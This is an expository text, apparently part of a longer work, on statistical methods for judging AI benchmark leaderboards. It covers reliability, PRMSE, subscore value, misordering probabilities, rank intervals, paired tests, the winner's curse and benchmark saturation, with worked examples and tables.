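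Kim recommends the empirical version as the middle one of three approximations. He regarded all three as inexact for EAP scores unless every response pattern has its own score. Liu and colleagues prove that this condition isn't needed, because if two patterns share an EAP score, the average ability of the AI models that produced them is still that score. The three figures can differ when the response model or the ability distribution doesn't match the data.

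Two further coefficients measure something different from the reliability of a summed score, and Milanzi, Molenberghs and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability Measures In Item Response Theory*, advise against using them as substitutes for it. The latent correlation treats each right or wrong answer as a crude record of some continuous response, and measures reliability as if we could see that response. Milanzi and colleagues found that it is almost always considerably higher than the reliability of the actual scores. The information-based coefficient is one minus the ratio of the average of 1 / I(θ) to the variance of ability. It works only for long tests and can be negative.

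The three-item example shows how far apart these figures can be:

| Coefficient | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel-forms reliability of the EAP score | Estimates from two parallel tests | 0.51 |
| Marginal reliability, 1984 formula | Average error variance and variance of estimates | 0.51 |
| Squared-correlation reliability of the EAP score | Estimates and ability | 0.50 |
| Marginal reliability, 1991 formula | Average posterior variance and variance of ability | 0.50 |
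| Latent correlation | Imagined continuous responses | 0.67 |
| Information-based coefficient | Average of 1 / I(θ) and variance of ability | about −0.2 |

The value is negative because three items provide almost no information about very strong or very weak AI models, so 1 / I(θ) is extremely large for those models.

PRMSE is also used in research on automated marking, where readers of the AI literature may well meet it first. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses it to evaluate AI models that mark school pupils' work. The hidden score there is the true score of a pupil's response under human marking, and the predictor is the AI model's mark. At least some responses need more than one human mark, because the true score cannot be separated from the marker's error using a single mark. The formula is related, but the AI model is the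 examiner, so the result does not show how precisely a benchmark measures AI models.

### Choosing between the coefficients

Liu and colleagues recommend choosing one coefficient according to the aim of the research, rather than reporting both. They recommend reliability for researchers who start from an observed score and want to know how well it reflects its true score, and PRMSE for those who start from a hidden score and want to know how well the data can predict it. They also advise against comparing the two values as though one could be better than the other.

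Readers of a leaderboard that publishes accuracy on 500 items want to know how much of the spread in the percentages would carry over to a parallel set of items. The reliability of accuracy measures this, and it was at least 0.98 in the earlier example with a wide spread of AI models. A PRMSE would measure the quality of a prediction of ability, which the leaderboard doesn't publish.

An evaluator who wants to study how ability changes with the computing power used in training should use EAP scores and report the PRMSE of ability, because the study is about ability and accuracy is only one way to measure it. Reporting the reliability of the EAP scores instead would overstate the precision, though only slightly when the benchmark is long and measures one ability.

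Leaderboards that publish estimated abilities fall between these cases. The publisher has to decide whether to claim that the estimates would be much the same on parallel items, which reliability measures, or that they are close to the models' true abilities, which PRMSE measures.

### Does a subscore add anything?

Benchmarks often report separate scores for parts of the test, such as coding, mathematics and law. A coding subscore uses only a fraction of the answers, so if coding performance correlates strongly with performance on the rest of the benchmark, the total score may predict an AI model's true coding score better than the subscore does.

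Shelby Haberman turned this into a test. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed judging a subscore by its mean squared error, and Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, set out the method in detail. It compares two predictions of the true subscore, one from the observed subscore and one from the total. Both are straight-line predictions from a single number, so these PRMSEs are simpler than the one for the full set of answers. The PRMSE of the observed subscore is just its reliability. The PRMSE of the total is

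Corr²(true subscore, true total) × Reliability(total)

The subscore adds value only if its own PRMSE is larger.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 20 of them on coding. Across AI models, the number of correct coding answers has a variance of 16 and a reliability of 0.80, so the true coding scores have a variance of 12.8. The score on the other 80 items has a variance of 144 and a reliability of 0.90, so its true scores have a variance of 129.6. If the true scores on the two parts correlate at 0.95, their covariance is 0.95 × √(12.8 × 129.6) = 38.7, and the variance of the total score is 16 + 144 + 2 × 38.7 = 237.4. The true coding score has a covariance of 12.8 + 38.7 = 51.5 with the total, so the total's PRMSE is 51.5² / (12.8 × 237.4) = 0.87. The coding subscore's PRMSE is only 0.80, so the total score is the better predictor of how good a model is at these coding tasks.

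The result depends heavily on that correlation:

| Correlation of true coding score with true score on the rest | PRMSE from coding subscore | PRMSE from total | PRMSE from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The correlation here is between true scores. Its estimate is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Without that correction, noise can make two subscores look more distinct than they are by lowering their correlation.

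Subscores on human exams often add no value beyond the total score. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 exams, 16 of which had no subscore that added value. Simulations in the same survey suggested that, to add value, a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a true-score correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores. On an exam for future primary-school teachers, with 30 items in each of four subjects, only the mathematics subscore added value. Its reliability was 0.85, higher than the PRMSE of 0.76 from the total score. The science subscore had a reliability of 0.72, lower than the PRMSE of 0.79 from the total.

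They also cut that exam into three shorter, roughly parallel forms with ten mathematics and ten science items each. On the first form, 384 people did well in mathematics and badly in science. Only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science on the second form. Of the people with the opposite profile, 49% scored higher in science on the second form. A chart of an AI model's strengths and weaknesses based on ten items per subject would deserve similar suspicion.

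*A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) gives a shortcut for test planning that estimates the ratio of the two PRMSEs as 1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂, where r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its true-score correlation with the rest of the test. A ratio above 1 means that the subscore adds value. The paper reports that the equation and Haberman's method led to the same decision for all twelve subscores on two professional exams. In its printed figures, however, two subscores are just below 1 by the equation and just above 1 by Haberman's method. The equation is good enough for rough planning but not for deciding close cases.

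Close cases are also hard to judge because the reliabilities and correlations are themselves estimates. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to apply standard statistical tests to the comparison. With only a few dozen AI models, a small advantage for either score could easily be due to chance.

The rules of thumb from human exams don't apply to very long benchmarks. If a coding section had 500 items and a reliability of 0.98, a total score with a reliability of 0.99 would predict true coding scores better than the coding subscore does only if true coding and total scores correlated above about 0.995. Nearly any real difference between coding and the rest would let the subscore pass. Passing would show that the subscore is precise, but the two scores could still rank AI models in almost the same order.

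### Borrowing from other data

The last column of the coding table gives the PRMSE when we predict the true coding score from the coding subscore and the total together. This PRMSE is the highest in every row. At a correlation of 0.95, adding the total raises PRMSE from 0.80 to 0.89. The improvement comes from the items on other subjects, since the coding items are the same.

This is legitimate for prediction. Liu and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire with ten items on impulsivity and ten on conscientiousness, two traits that are negatively correlated. A researcher who wants a pure impulsivity score should add up the ten impulsivity items and report the reliability of the sum, but one who wants to predict impulsivity as well as possible should use all twenty items and report PRMSE. The extra data don't have to come from test items. An AI model's size, or its score on another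 benchmark, could also raise the PRMSE of coding ability. A high PRMSE is therefore weak evidence for the quality of a set of coding items unless the prediction used only those items.

Borrowing also pulls the estimated scores of unusual test-takers towards what is typical. Sinharay and colleagues describe an imaginary candidate on the teachers' exam who scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but had a total close to average. Her estimated true score in mathematics is 13.1 from her mathematics score alone, 18.3 from her total, and 14.4 from the best combination of the two. The combination is more accurate across all candidates, with a PRMSE of 0.87 instead of 0.85, but it overestimates her ability if she really is weak in mathematics.

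Two groups have argued that such combined scores are not valid as subscores, but Sinharay, Haberman and Wainer have defended them. They compare these scores to car insurance premiums, which depend on a driver's education and marital status as well as driving record, because all of these help to predict future driving. That defence suits an evaluator forecasting how an AI model will do on new coding tasks. It is much less convincing for a public coding leaderboard, where one AI model could overtake another by improving its answers on law.

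## What a coefficient says about the order of two AI models

Reliability and PRMSE are shares of variance, but a leaderboard is an order. To connect the two, we can draw two AI models at random from the population and ask how often the one with the higher score has the lower ability. Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, works out the probability for normally distributed abilities and errors. If r is the squared correlation between score and ability, then

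P(wrong order) = arccos(√r) / π

For EAP scores, r is the PRMSE. For accuracy, r can be the reliability, which is the squared correlation between observed and true accuracy. Ranking AI models by true accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by ability, as long as the chance of success rises with ability on every item.

### Two random AI models

Let D be the gap in ability between the two AI models and X the gap in their scores, both rescaled to a variance of 1. Each gap averages zero, because we drew both AI models from the same population, and the two gaps correlate at √r, just as ability and score do. We can therefore write

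X = √r D + √(1 − r) E

where E is noise, independent of D and also with a variance of 1. Now plot each pair of AI models as a point with coordinates D and E. These points scatter evenly in all directions around the origin, so the probability of any wedge is its angle divided by 2π. The line D = 0 separates positive from negative gaps in ability, and the line X = 0 does the same for gaps in score. The lines cross at an angle of arccos(√r). The two gaps have opposite signs in the two wedges between the lines, which together have probability 2 arccos(√r) / 2π.

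| r | Random pair in the wrong order | Wrong pairs among 40 AI models (780 pairs) | Random pair changes order between parallel tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 195 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 15% | 115 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 80 | 14% |
| 0.98 | 4.5% | 35 | 6.4% |
| 0.99 | 3.2% | 25 | 4.5% |

The last column comes from another of Baker's formulas. For two parallel tests of reliability r, the chance that a random pair of models changes order from one test to the other is arccos(r) / π. This is higher than the chance that one test puts a pair in the wrong order, because both tests contain errors. Nobody observes the true order, but anyone with a response matrix, such as a benchmark's publisher, can check the chance of a reversal. They can split the items into parallel halves, find the share of pairs that change order, and compare it with the formula, using the reliability of a half.

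The share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order falls slowly as the reliability r rises. Near r = 1, arccos(√r) is close to √(1 − r), so halving that share means cutting 1 − r to a quarter of its value. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this requires about four times as many items.

The formula has several limits. It averages over all pairs, including the many that any reasonable test would order correctly. It assumes normal distributions, but a real leaderboard may have a long tail of weak AI models and a cluster near the top. It also ignores ties, which matter on short tests. In the three-item example, two random AI models get the same EAP score about 19% of the time.

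The top of a list is harder to get right than the order as a whole. Under the same normal assumptions, about 74% of the AI models that truly belong in the top 5% would score in the top 5% at r = 0.90, and about 92% at r = 0.99. Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, found the same contrast when ranking genes by relevance to cancer. Noise reduced the accuracy of the list of top genes much more than it reduced Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

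### The odds for a particular pair

Readers of a leaderboard can see the gap between two AI models, which tells them more than an average over random pairs. Suppose the EAP scores of A and B differ by d, and that the answers leave each ability with a roughly normal distribution of standard deviation s, the posterior SD. The difference between the two abilities then has mean d and standard deviation s√2, so

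P(A has the higher ability) = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If the two posterior SDs differ, the square root of the sum of their squares replaces s√2. A typical value of s is √(1 − PRMSE), or 0.32 standard deviations of ability at a PRMSE of 0.90.

| Gap in EAP scores (SDs of ability) | PRMSE 0.80 | PRMSE 0.90 | PRMSE 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
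| 0.06 | 54% | 55% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 67% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 87% | over 99% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 99% | over 99% |

The gap in the top row is roughly the distance between neighbours in the middle of a leaderboard of forty AI models with normally distributed abilities. Even at a PRMSE of 0.99, the odds that such neighbours are in the right order are only about two to one. Two AI models drawn at random are typically about one standard deviation apart, so a test can order 90% of random pairs correctly and still order neighbours little better than chance. For 95% confidence in the order of a pair, the gap must be about 0.74 standard deviations at a PRMSE of 0.90 and 0.23 at a PRMSE of 0.99.

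These probabilities assume that the response model is right and its item parameters are known. Uncertainty about either pulls them closer to one half. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) computes the probability for every pair among 12 AI models, using a response model built on a neural network. Only 2 of the 66 pairs reached 95% confidence in either direction, and the intervals overlapped for every pair of neighbours in the ranking.

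A publisher can respond by ranking less finely. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) ranks 76 names by how likely employers were to contact applicants who used them. For names with adjacent ranks, the probability that the stated order was correct was close to one half. The full ranking had an expected discordance rate of 0.28. Putting names in different grades only if their order was about 80% certain left two grades, but lowered the rate to 0.07. Grades don't order the items within them, so two grades might not help someone much in choosing among the best few AI models.

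### Why more right answers point to higher ability

Most leaderboards rank by accuracy and never compute an EAP score. This practice can be defended with Grayson's 1988 proof that, for right-or-wrong items, the summed score stochastically orders ability. This means that, for any level of ability, the share of AI models above it is at least as large among those with 61 right answers as among those with 60. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2025) revive this result in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, and believe psychometricians largely ignored it.

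The proof depends on how the evidence changes with one more right answer. Pick one item, let p be the chance of getting it right, and let qₖ be the probability of exactly k right answers on all the others. The probability of k + 1 right answers in total, divided by the probability of k, is

(p qₖ + (1 − p) qₖ₊₁) / (p qₖ₋₁ + (1 − p) qₖ)

This ratio never falls as p rises if qₖ² is at least qₖ₋₁ × qₖ₊₁, which holds for any sum of independent right-or-wrong answers. Greater ability raises p on every item or leaves it unchanged. A higher summed score is therefore relatively more probable at higher abilities, so observing one shifts the whole distribution of plausible abilities upwards. In the three-item example, the average abilities for summed scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are −0.96, −0.34, 0.37 and 1.22.

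The argument requires a single ability, local independence, item response curves that never fall as ability rises, and the same items for every AI model. It does not require the 2PL formula or any estimate of discrimination. The guarantee applies to AI models grouped by total score, so knowing which items two models got right can still reverse their order. On a three-item test with discriminations of 1, 1 and 3, a model that gets only the third item right has a higher EAP score than one that gets only the first two right.

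The guarantee also fails for items with partial credit, such as a coding task marked from 0 to 5. Sijtsma and colleagues cite simulations in which the summed score still ordered test-takers correctly in most cases, with small errors between nearly adjacent scores. In their own simulations with right-or-wrong items, the summed score often correlated better with true ability than the estimated ability did, and the estimate never did much better. They used a weighted maximum likelihood estimate, so the finding does not apply directly to EAP scores. Still, it suggests that ranking by accuracy loses little when the item parameters are themselves uncertain, as they are with a few dozen AI models.

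### Comparing two AI models on the same items

Some leaderboards print an error bar beside each accuracy, and readers check whether the bars overlap. This wastes information if both AI models answered the same items. In the earlier example, model A got 82% of 1,000 items right and model B got 81%. If we treat their answers as separate samples, the standard error is about 1.2 points for each accuracy and 1.7 points for the gap, so a one-point gap is very weak evidence that A is better.

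*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends using the paired variance instead. If A and B now stand for the two AI models' scores on an item,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Two AI models tend to get the same hard items wrong and the same easy items right, so the covariance between their scores is usually positive. Separate error bars omit this covariance. A paired comparison removes the difficulty that the models share, and only the items on which they disagree affect the gap. Suppose model A leads model B by 1 point on a benchmark of 1,000 items. If they disagree on 100 items, A got 55 of them right and B got 45, and the standard error of the gap is 1.0 point, as large as the gap itself. If they disagree on only 20, A got 15 right and B got 5, and the standard error is 0.45 points, less than half the gap. The published accuracies are the same in both cases, so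 readers need the results for individual items to calculate the paired standard error.

Pairing helps more in some evaluations than in others. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), an evaluation of 58 AI models, paired tests separated 54 of the 1,653 pairs of models, while unpaired tests on the same scores separated none. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six older open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their accuracies ranged from 24% to 29%. Pairing cut the standard error of the difference between two models from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.3, but five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level with or without it.

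Only three of those five remained significant after a correction for making 15 comparisons. When models are equally good, a 5% test gives a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty on average, and a leaderboard involves many comparisons. In a simulation with four equally good AI models, Mandujano Reyes found that uncorrected tests produced at least one false difference 19% of the time.

The correction for 1,653 pairs is so severe that a pair can fail the test even when its order is probably right. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* projects that, with 80 items, the reliability for relative comparisons would be 0.57 on its imagination measure and 0.77 on its hallucination measure. About 23% of random pairs would then be in the wrong order on the imagination measure and 16% on the hallucination measure, according to the misordering formula. So roughly four in five pairs in a table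 could be in the right order even though the tests confirm only 3% of them.

### Rank intervals

A rank interval combines pairwise comparisons into a range of plausible ranks for each AI model. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a pair as resolved if the confidence interval for the difference between the two models excludes zero. If three models on a leaderboard of forty are clearly better than model A and thirty are clearly worse, A's rank lies between 4 and 10. The confidence intervals must be wide enough to allow for the number of pairwise comparisons, and wider still for all forty rank intervals to be right at once.

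The width of a rank interval depends on which part of the data the analyst treats as a random sample. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) ranked 15 AI models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt, which gave 570,000 scored answers per AI model. When every answer was treated as a separate observation, each AI model's rank interval covered a single place. When the 57 subjects were treated as a sample from a wider range of subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three AI models could plausibly have been fourth. Differences between subjects mattered more than differences in wording, since resampling the prompt wordings gave narrow intervals again, even with only 57 wordings.

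The average scores and the ranking were the same in all three analyses. The intervals that contain only one rank hold only for that set of questions and prompts, and treating 570,000 related answers as independent exaggerates the evidence. The wider intervals are more suitable for choosing an AI model for a new subject. Even the narrow intervals may reflect trivial differences in score. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted only differences of more than two percentage points, the intervals overlapped in every analysis.

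Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build a rank interval for each AI model on each task, then combine these into a prediction interval for the model's rank on a task it has not yet taken. They applied this method to 44 machine-learning models on 51 datasets of tabular data. Two of the leading models had the same prediction interval for different reasons. One had wide rank intervals on most datasets, while the other's rank was well determined on some datasets and poorly determined on others. The settings used for these prediction intervals guarantee only 45% coverage of the true rank on a new task.

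*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* also warns about the bootstrap, a common shortcut that repeatedly draws items from the benchmark with replacement and recomputes the ranks each time. In simulations without ties in true performance, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time. With ties, coverage dropped to 66%, while intervals built from corrected pairwise tests stayed at 98%. Noise puts one of two tied models ahead, and the bootstrap treats that accidental gap as real. Leaderboards have the most trouble ranking models that are nearly tied, so bootstrap intervals may be too narrow where readers most need them.

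Some rankings still look stable by this method. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) resampled 330 problems from materials research 10,000 times and ranked five general-purpose AI models each time. GPT-6-Astra came first in 97% of the resamples, and it and GPT-6-Sol took the top two places in 94%. However, a paired test found no significant difference between their scores of 53.7% and 51.4%. The two results are consistent, because if Sol overtakes Astra in up to 3% of resamples, a two-sided test would have a p-value of up to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold. The top place is fairly secure, but the lower places are not. The other three models scored 47.6%, 47.3% and 45.0%, and the tests did not separate Claude Opus 5.5, at 47.3%, from either of the other two.

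*TraceDance* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks built from records of real use, found three groups among nine AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of 5,000 resamples, with a lead of 4.2 points. The next four models had rank intervals within places 2 to 5, and the last four within places 6 to 9. The evidence supports a clear winner and a boundary between the two groups of four, but no order within either group.

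### The winner's curse

Noise distorts the leader's score as well as its rank. Suppose ten AI models each have a true accuracy of 80% on benchmarks of 500 items. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score nearly 83% on average. The top model's score usually owes something to luck, a selection effect economists call the winner's curse.

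In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck contributes to the score at each rank on 14 benchmarks. They resampled fewer tasks than each benchmark contains, for example 268 out of 500, because the ordinary bootstrap handles ties badly. In each resample, they ranked the AI models again and measured how far the AI model at each rank scored above its own score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled this excess to account for the smaller number of tasks.

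A February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, contained 173 entries, each an AI model together with its agent software. Two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to that score. The leaders had only a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of ranking first in a resample, against 26.4% for the third-place entry. Both leaders' 80% rank intervals ran from 1 to 6, and 13 entries formed the top tier, a group whose rank intervals all share at least one place. During 2025 the record on this benchmark rose 13 times, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

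The adjustment to the leader's score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a set of 50 instruction-following tasks. On that set, 19 of 81 AI models shared the top tier. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one AI model in the top tier. As a check, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

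This is good evidence that published top scores tend to be too high, though the correction is approximate. The theory treats the AI models within a tier as exactly equal, and the correction can be too large when the true gaps between them are about as large as the noise. It also accounts only for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains. Variation between runs of the AI models or the judges adds further error, which raises the smallest detectable gap on judged benchmarks.

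EAP scores deal with the winner's curse in another way. Choosing an AI model because of its answers does not change the average ability given those answers, so the leader's EAP score is not inflated on average if the response model and the ability distribution are right. The method of Xu and colleagues needs neither assumption, but it requires the tasks to be independent draws from a common pool.

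### High reliability with wide rank intervals

A benchmark like SWE-bench Verified can have 13 entries in its top tier and still be highly reliable. If its true scores were spread as widely as in the earlier 500-item example, its reliability would be about 0.98. Unlike a single reliability coefficient, rank intervals show where in the ranking the order is uncertain. They can show that the top models are hard to tell apart while those in the middle are well ordered, or the reverse.

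Rank intervals also depend on the number of competitors. If ten AI models as good as the leader joined a list of 200, the leader's interval could widen from first place alone to places 1 to 11, although its score would be just as precise and reliability would barely change. The intervals also depend on the confidence level. When Xu and colleagues raised the level from 80% to 95%, the top tier on SWE-bench Verified grew from 13 entries to 24, and at 99% it grew to 29. Calculating reliability doesn't require choosing a confidence level. A developer can also use reliability in the Spearman–Brown formula to predict how reliable the benchmark would be with another 500 items.

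Ranks don't show the size of the gap between models, so a difference of one place can mean a tenth of a point or ten points. Nearly equal AI models or too short a test can produce both wide rank intervals and low reliability. The standard error of the gap helps to distinguish these two causes. If model A leads model B by 0.2 points with a standard error of half a point, their true scores are close, and it may not matter which ranks higher. If the standard error is five points, their true scores could be far apart, and the benchmark needs more items to determine whether they are.

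## Which AI models the spread is measured over

The AI models in the 500-item example ranged from weak to strong, and their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15. Suppose a reader cares only about a group of leading AI models whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.03. To keep the comparison simple, let their mean accuracy still be 0.70. The items are the same, and the error variance is still at most 0.00042. The variance of true scores, however, drops from 0.0225 to 0.0009, so

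Reliability ≥ 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00042) = 0.68

The reliability was 0.98 for the wider group. By the misordering formula, about 4% of random pairs of models would be in the wrong order in that group, compared with about 19% in the narrower one.

### Restriction of range

Psychometricians call this effect restriction of range. The same benchmark gives very different coefficients as the group narrows:

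| SD of true accuracy | Reliability, at least | Random pairs in the wrong order, at most | Items needed for a reliability of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.98 | 4% | 84 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 6% | 189 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 12% | 756 |
| 0.03 | 0.68 | 19% | 2,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 36% | 18,900 |

Halving the spread quadruples the number of items needed for a given reliability. The developer would need 12,500 items of the same kind to get reliability back to 0.98 for the leading group.

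PRMSE falls in the same way. For the three-item test, it is 0.496 when ability has a standard deviation of 1, but below 0.05 when the standard deviation is 0.2. The formula for EAP scores includes the distribution of ability in the model population, so the same answers give a score closer to the population's average when the models vary less in ability.

Item parameters depend less than reliability does on which models take the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that they still depend on the test-takers, but part of that dependence comes only from where the scale's zero is set. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) relies on the fact that, if the Rasch model holds, difficulties estimated from two suitable groups differ only by a constant. Reliability, by contrast, changes with the spread of ability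 in the group even when the items are perfectly stable.

The spread of ability can vary greatly with the group of AI models measured. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a response model to 4,605 scores of 782 AI models on 64 benchmarks to build a price index of AI services. Zhu estimates the variance of ability at 0.825 around a single overall mean, but at only 0.275 around the mean of the AI models that first had a listed price in the same month. With the median standard error of 0.135, the reliability of the ability estimates would be roughly 0.98 for the whole collection and 0.94 within a monthly group. Reliability falls only modestly because the monthly groups still mix large and small AI models. Selecting models by strength can narrow the spread much more. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that differences between systems made up less than 3% of the variance among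 ten leading AI models on two sets of items scored by AI judges, though they made up 16% on a third set, Arena-Hard.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give the same warning about their own coefficients for benchmarks of AI agents. A tightly clustered group of leading AI models lowers reliability however good the benchmark is, so they recommend re-estimating reliability as the set of competing models changes. A low value may mean only that the models are too close together for the benchmark to separate them.

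### What counts as the population

An exam board can define its population as everyone who applied in a given year and draw a random sample from it. The AI models tested on a benchmark are not a random sample, because developers choose which models to release and evaluators choose which of those to test.

A coefficient can describe a fixed list of AI models, such as the forty on a leaderboard, in which case those forty are the whole population and the coefficient applies only to them. It can also describe a wider class that includes models not yet released, but then we have to assume that the tested models resemble the rest. That assumption is doubtful when developers publish only their successes and when each new generation is stronger than the last. Hardy and colleagues limit their claims to current leaderboards and competitors, and note that their statistical methods don't correct for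 selective testing or reporting.

The broadest rule for choosing the list is to include every publicly available AI model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues came close, with 192 open and proprietary chat models ranging from one billion to about a trillion parameters. A broad list helps to estimate item parameters and suits research on how ability grows with size or over time. But a developer who releases twenty variants then counts twenty times as much as one who releases a single model. Counting different settings as separate models can add still more entries. Hardy and colleagues, for example, do this for GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning effort.

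A broad list of models can also produce a high reliability that is of little use to a buyer. Suppose twenty leading AI models have true accuracies around 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.03. On 500 items, their scores have a reliability of about 0.78. Adding twenty old models with true accuracies around 0.45 and the same standard deviation raises the reliability to 0.99, but the order of the leading models is exactly as uncertain as before. The misordering formula gives 3% of all pairs in the wrong order, while the correct figure is about 9%. The formula is wrong here because it assumes a normal distribution, and these models form two widely separated groups, with almost all the misordered pairs inside a group.

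Taking one AI model from each developer removes most of the near-copies. It also matches a question journalists and investors often ask, which is whose best model is ahead. But only a dozen or two models remain, too few to estimate their spread precisely. The reliability can also change depending on whether each developer is represented by its most capable, most popular or cheapest model, and on whether small developers are included. With only one model per developer, the list can't be used to measure how well the benchmark separates a company's new model from its previous one.

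For a buyer, the relevant population is the set of AI models under consideration, perhaps eight that meet a budget and a privacy requirement. If the benchmark's reliability over those eight is low, it is a poor basis for choosing between them, even if its reliability is high over a longer list. But publishers can't report a coefficient for every buyer, because shortlists differ and new releases soon make them out of date. Buyers also shouldn't use the same scores to draw up the shortlist and to estimate the benchmark's reliability over it, because models that made the list partly through luck have errors that are no longer independent of their true scores.

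The best default for a public leaderboard is probably to measure the spread over a dated list of current AI models, with near-copies removed, and to report a separate reliability coefficient for the top-ranked models. The broad list is still useful for estimating the item parameters, because the AI models used to calibrate a benchmark can differ from those whose spread the coefficient describes.

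### Error also varies with ability

The error can change as well as the spread of true scores, and it can move in opposite directions on the accuracy and ability scales. Suppose all 500 items have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. For an AI model with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points for accuracy and 0.07 for ability. At a true accuracy of 97%, the standard error of accuracy falls to 0.8 points, but that of ability rises to 0.17. Nearly every answer is right at that level, so repeated tests would give similar percentages, but so would testing AI models with quite different abilities.

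A single reliability or PRMSE averages over these differences. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 AI models on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The split-half reliability was 0.96, but test information peaked at an ability of −0.35, where most of the models were, and dropped sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest were. The average accuracy was only 17%, so a benchmark can be hard and still measure the strongest models less precisely than the others.

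The shape of that information curve is uncertain. With so few AI models, the peak moved when Sharma and colleagues restarted the estimation from different values. They also capped the estimated discriminations at 5, which lowered between 14% and 26% of them. Even in mathematics and the humanities, which had the smallest share of their information at high abilities, about 41% of it was at abilities above 0, so the data support lower precision at high abilities but not a complete loss of it.

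### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the strongest AI models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer separate them. The test provides little information about these models because an item's information shrinks towards zero as the chance of solving it approaches 1. An item that every strong model solves doesn't help rank those models, although it may still separate weak models well.

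With a discrimination of 1.5, the number of items needed for a standard error of 0.2 depends on how easy they are for the AI model in question:

| Chance of a right answer on each item | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 45 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 70 |
| 95% | 0.11 | 234 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 1,123 |

Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, a benchmark of materials science questions. Chen and colleagues found a gap of 18.7 points between the same two models on the harder problems of FrontierMat. FrontierMat also contains 129 problems, out of 330, that none of the general-purpose AI models they tested solved. These problems don't help to rank today's AI models, but they may help to rank stronger ones if the problems are solvable and their official answers are right.

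Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation by the five highest-scoring AI models on a benchmark. They divide the gap between first and fifth place by its standard error, call the result R, and compute the index

S = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, nearly half of 60 widely used text benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and keeping the test questions private made little difference.

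Akhtar and colleagues measured the spread over five models because most of their benchmarks had scores for only about five to seven recent, highly capable AI models. A longer list would include older ones. When they used three models instead, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 48% kept the same label on a five-step scale from very low to very high saturation.

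Their choice of standard error matters even more. They calculate it from the square root of the number of items, rather than the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated just because of their size. Suppose the first and fifth AI models score 90% and 86% on 500 items. The ordinary standard error of the gap is 2.1 points, which gives an index of 0.02, or low saturation. Using the square root treats the benchmark as if it had about 22 items, which raises the standard error to 9.7 points and the index to 0.84, or high saturation. The finding that saturation is common is plausible, but the estimate that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on this adjustment.

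The index also does not distinguish a solved benchmark from one on which the leading models all have similarly low scores, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Stagnation may end when AI models improve, but a benchmark near its ceiling needs harder items.

### Choosing items near an AI model's ability

If matched items are the most informative, an evaluator can give each AI model the items whose difficulty is closest to its ability, as in the adaptive test of Li and colleagues. In the last table, an item with a 50% chance of success gives about as much information as five items with a 95% chance.

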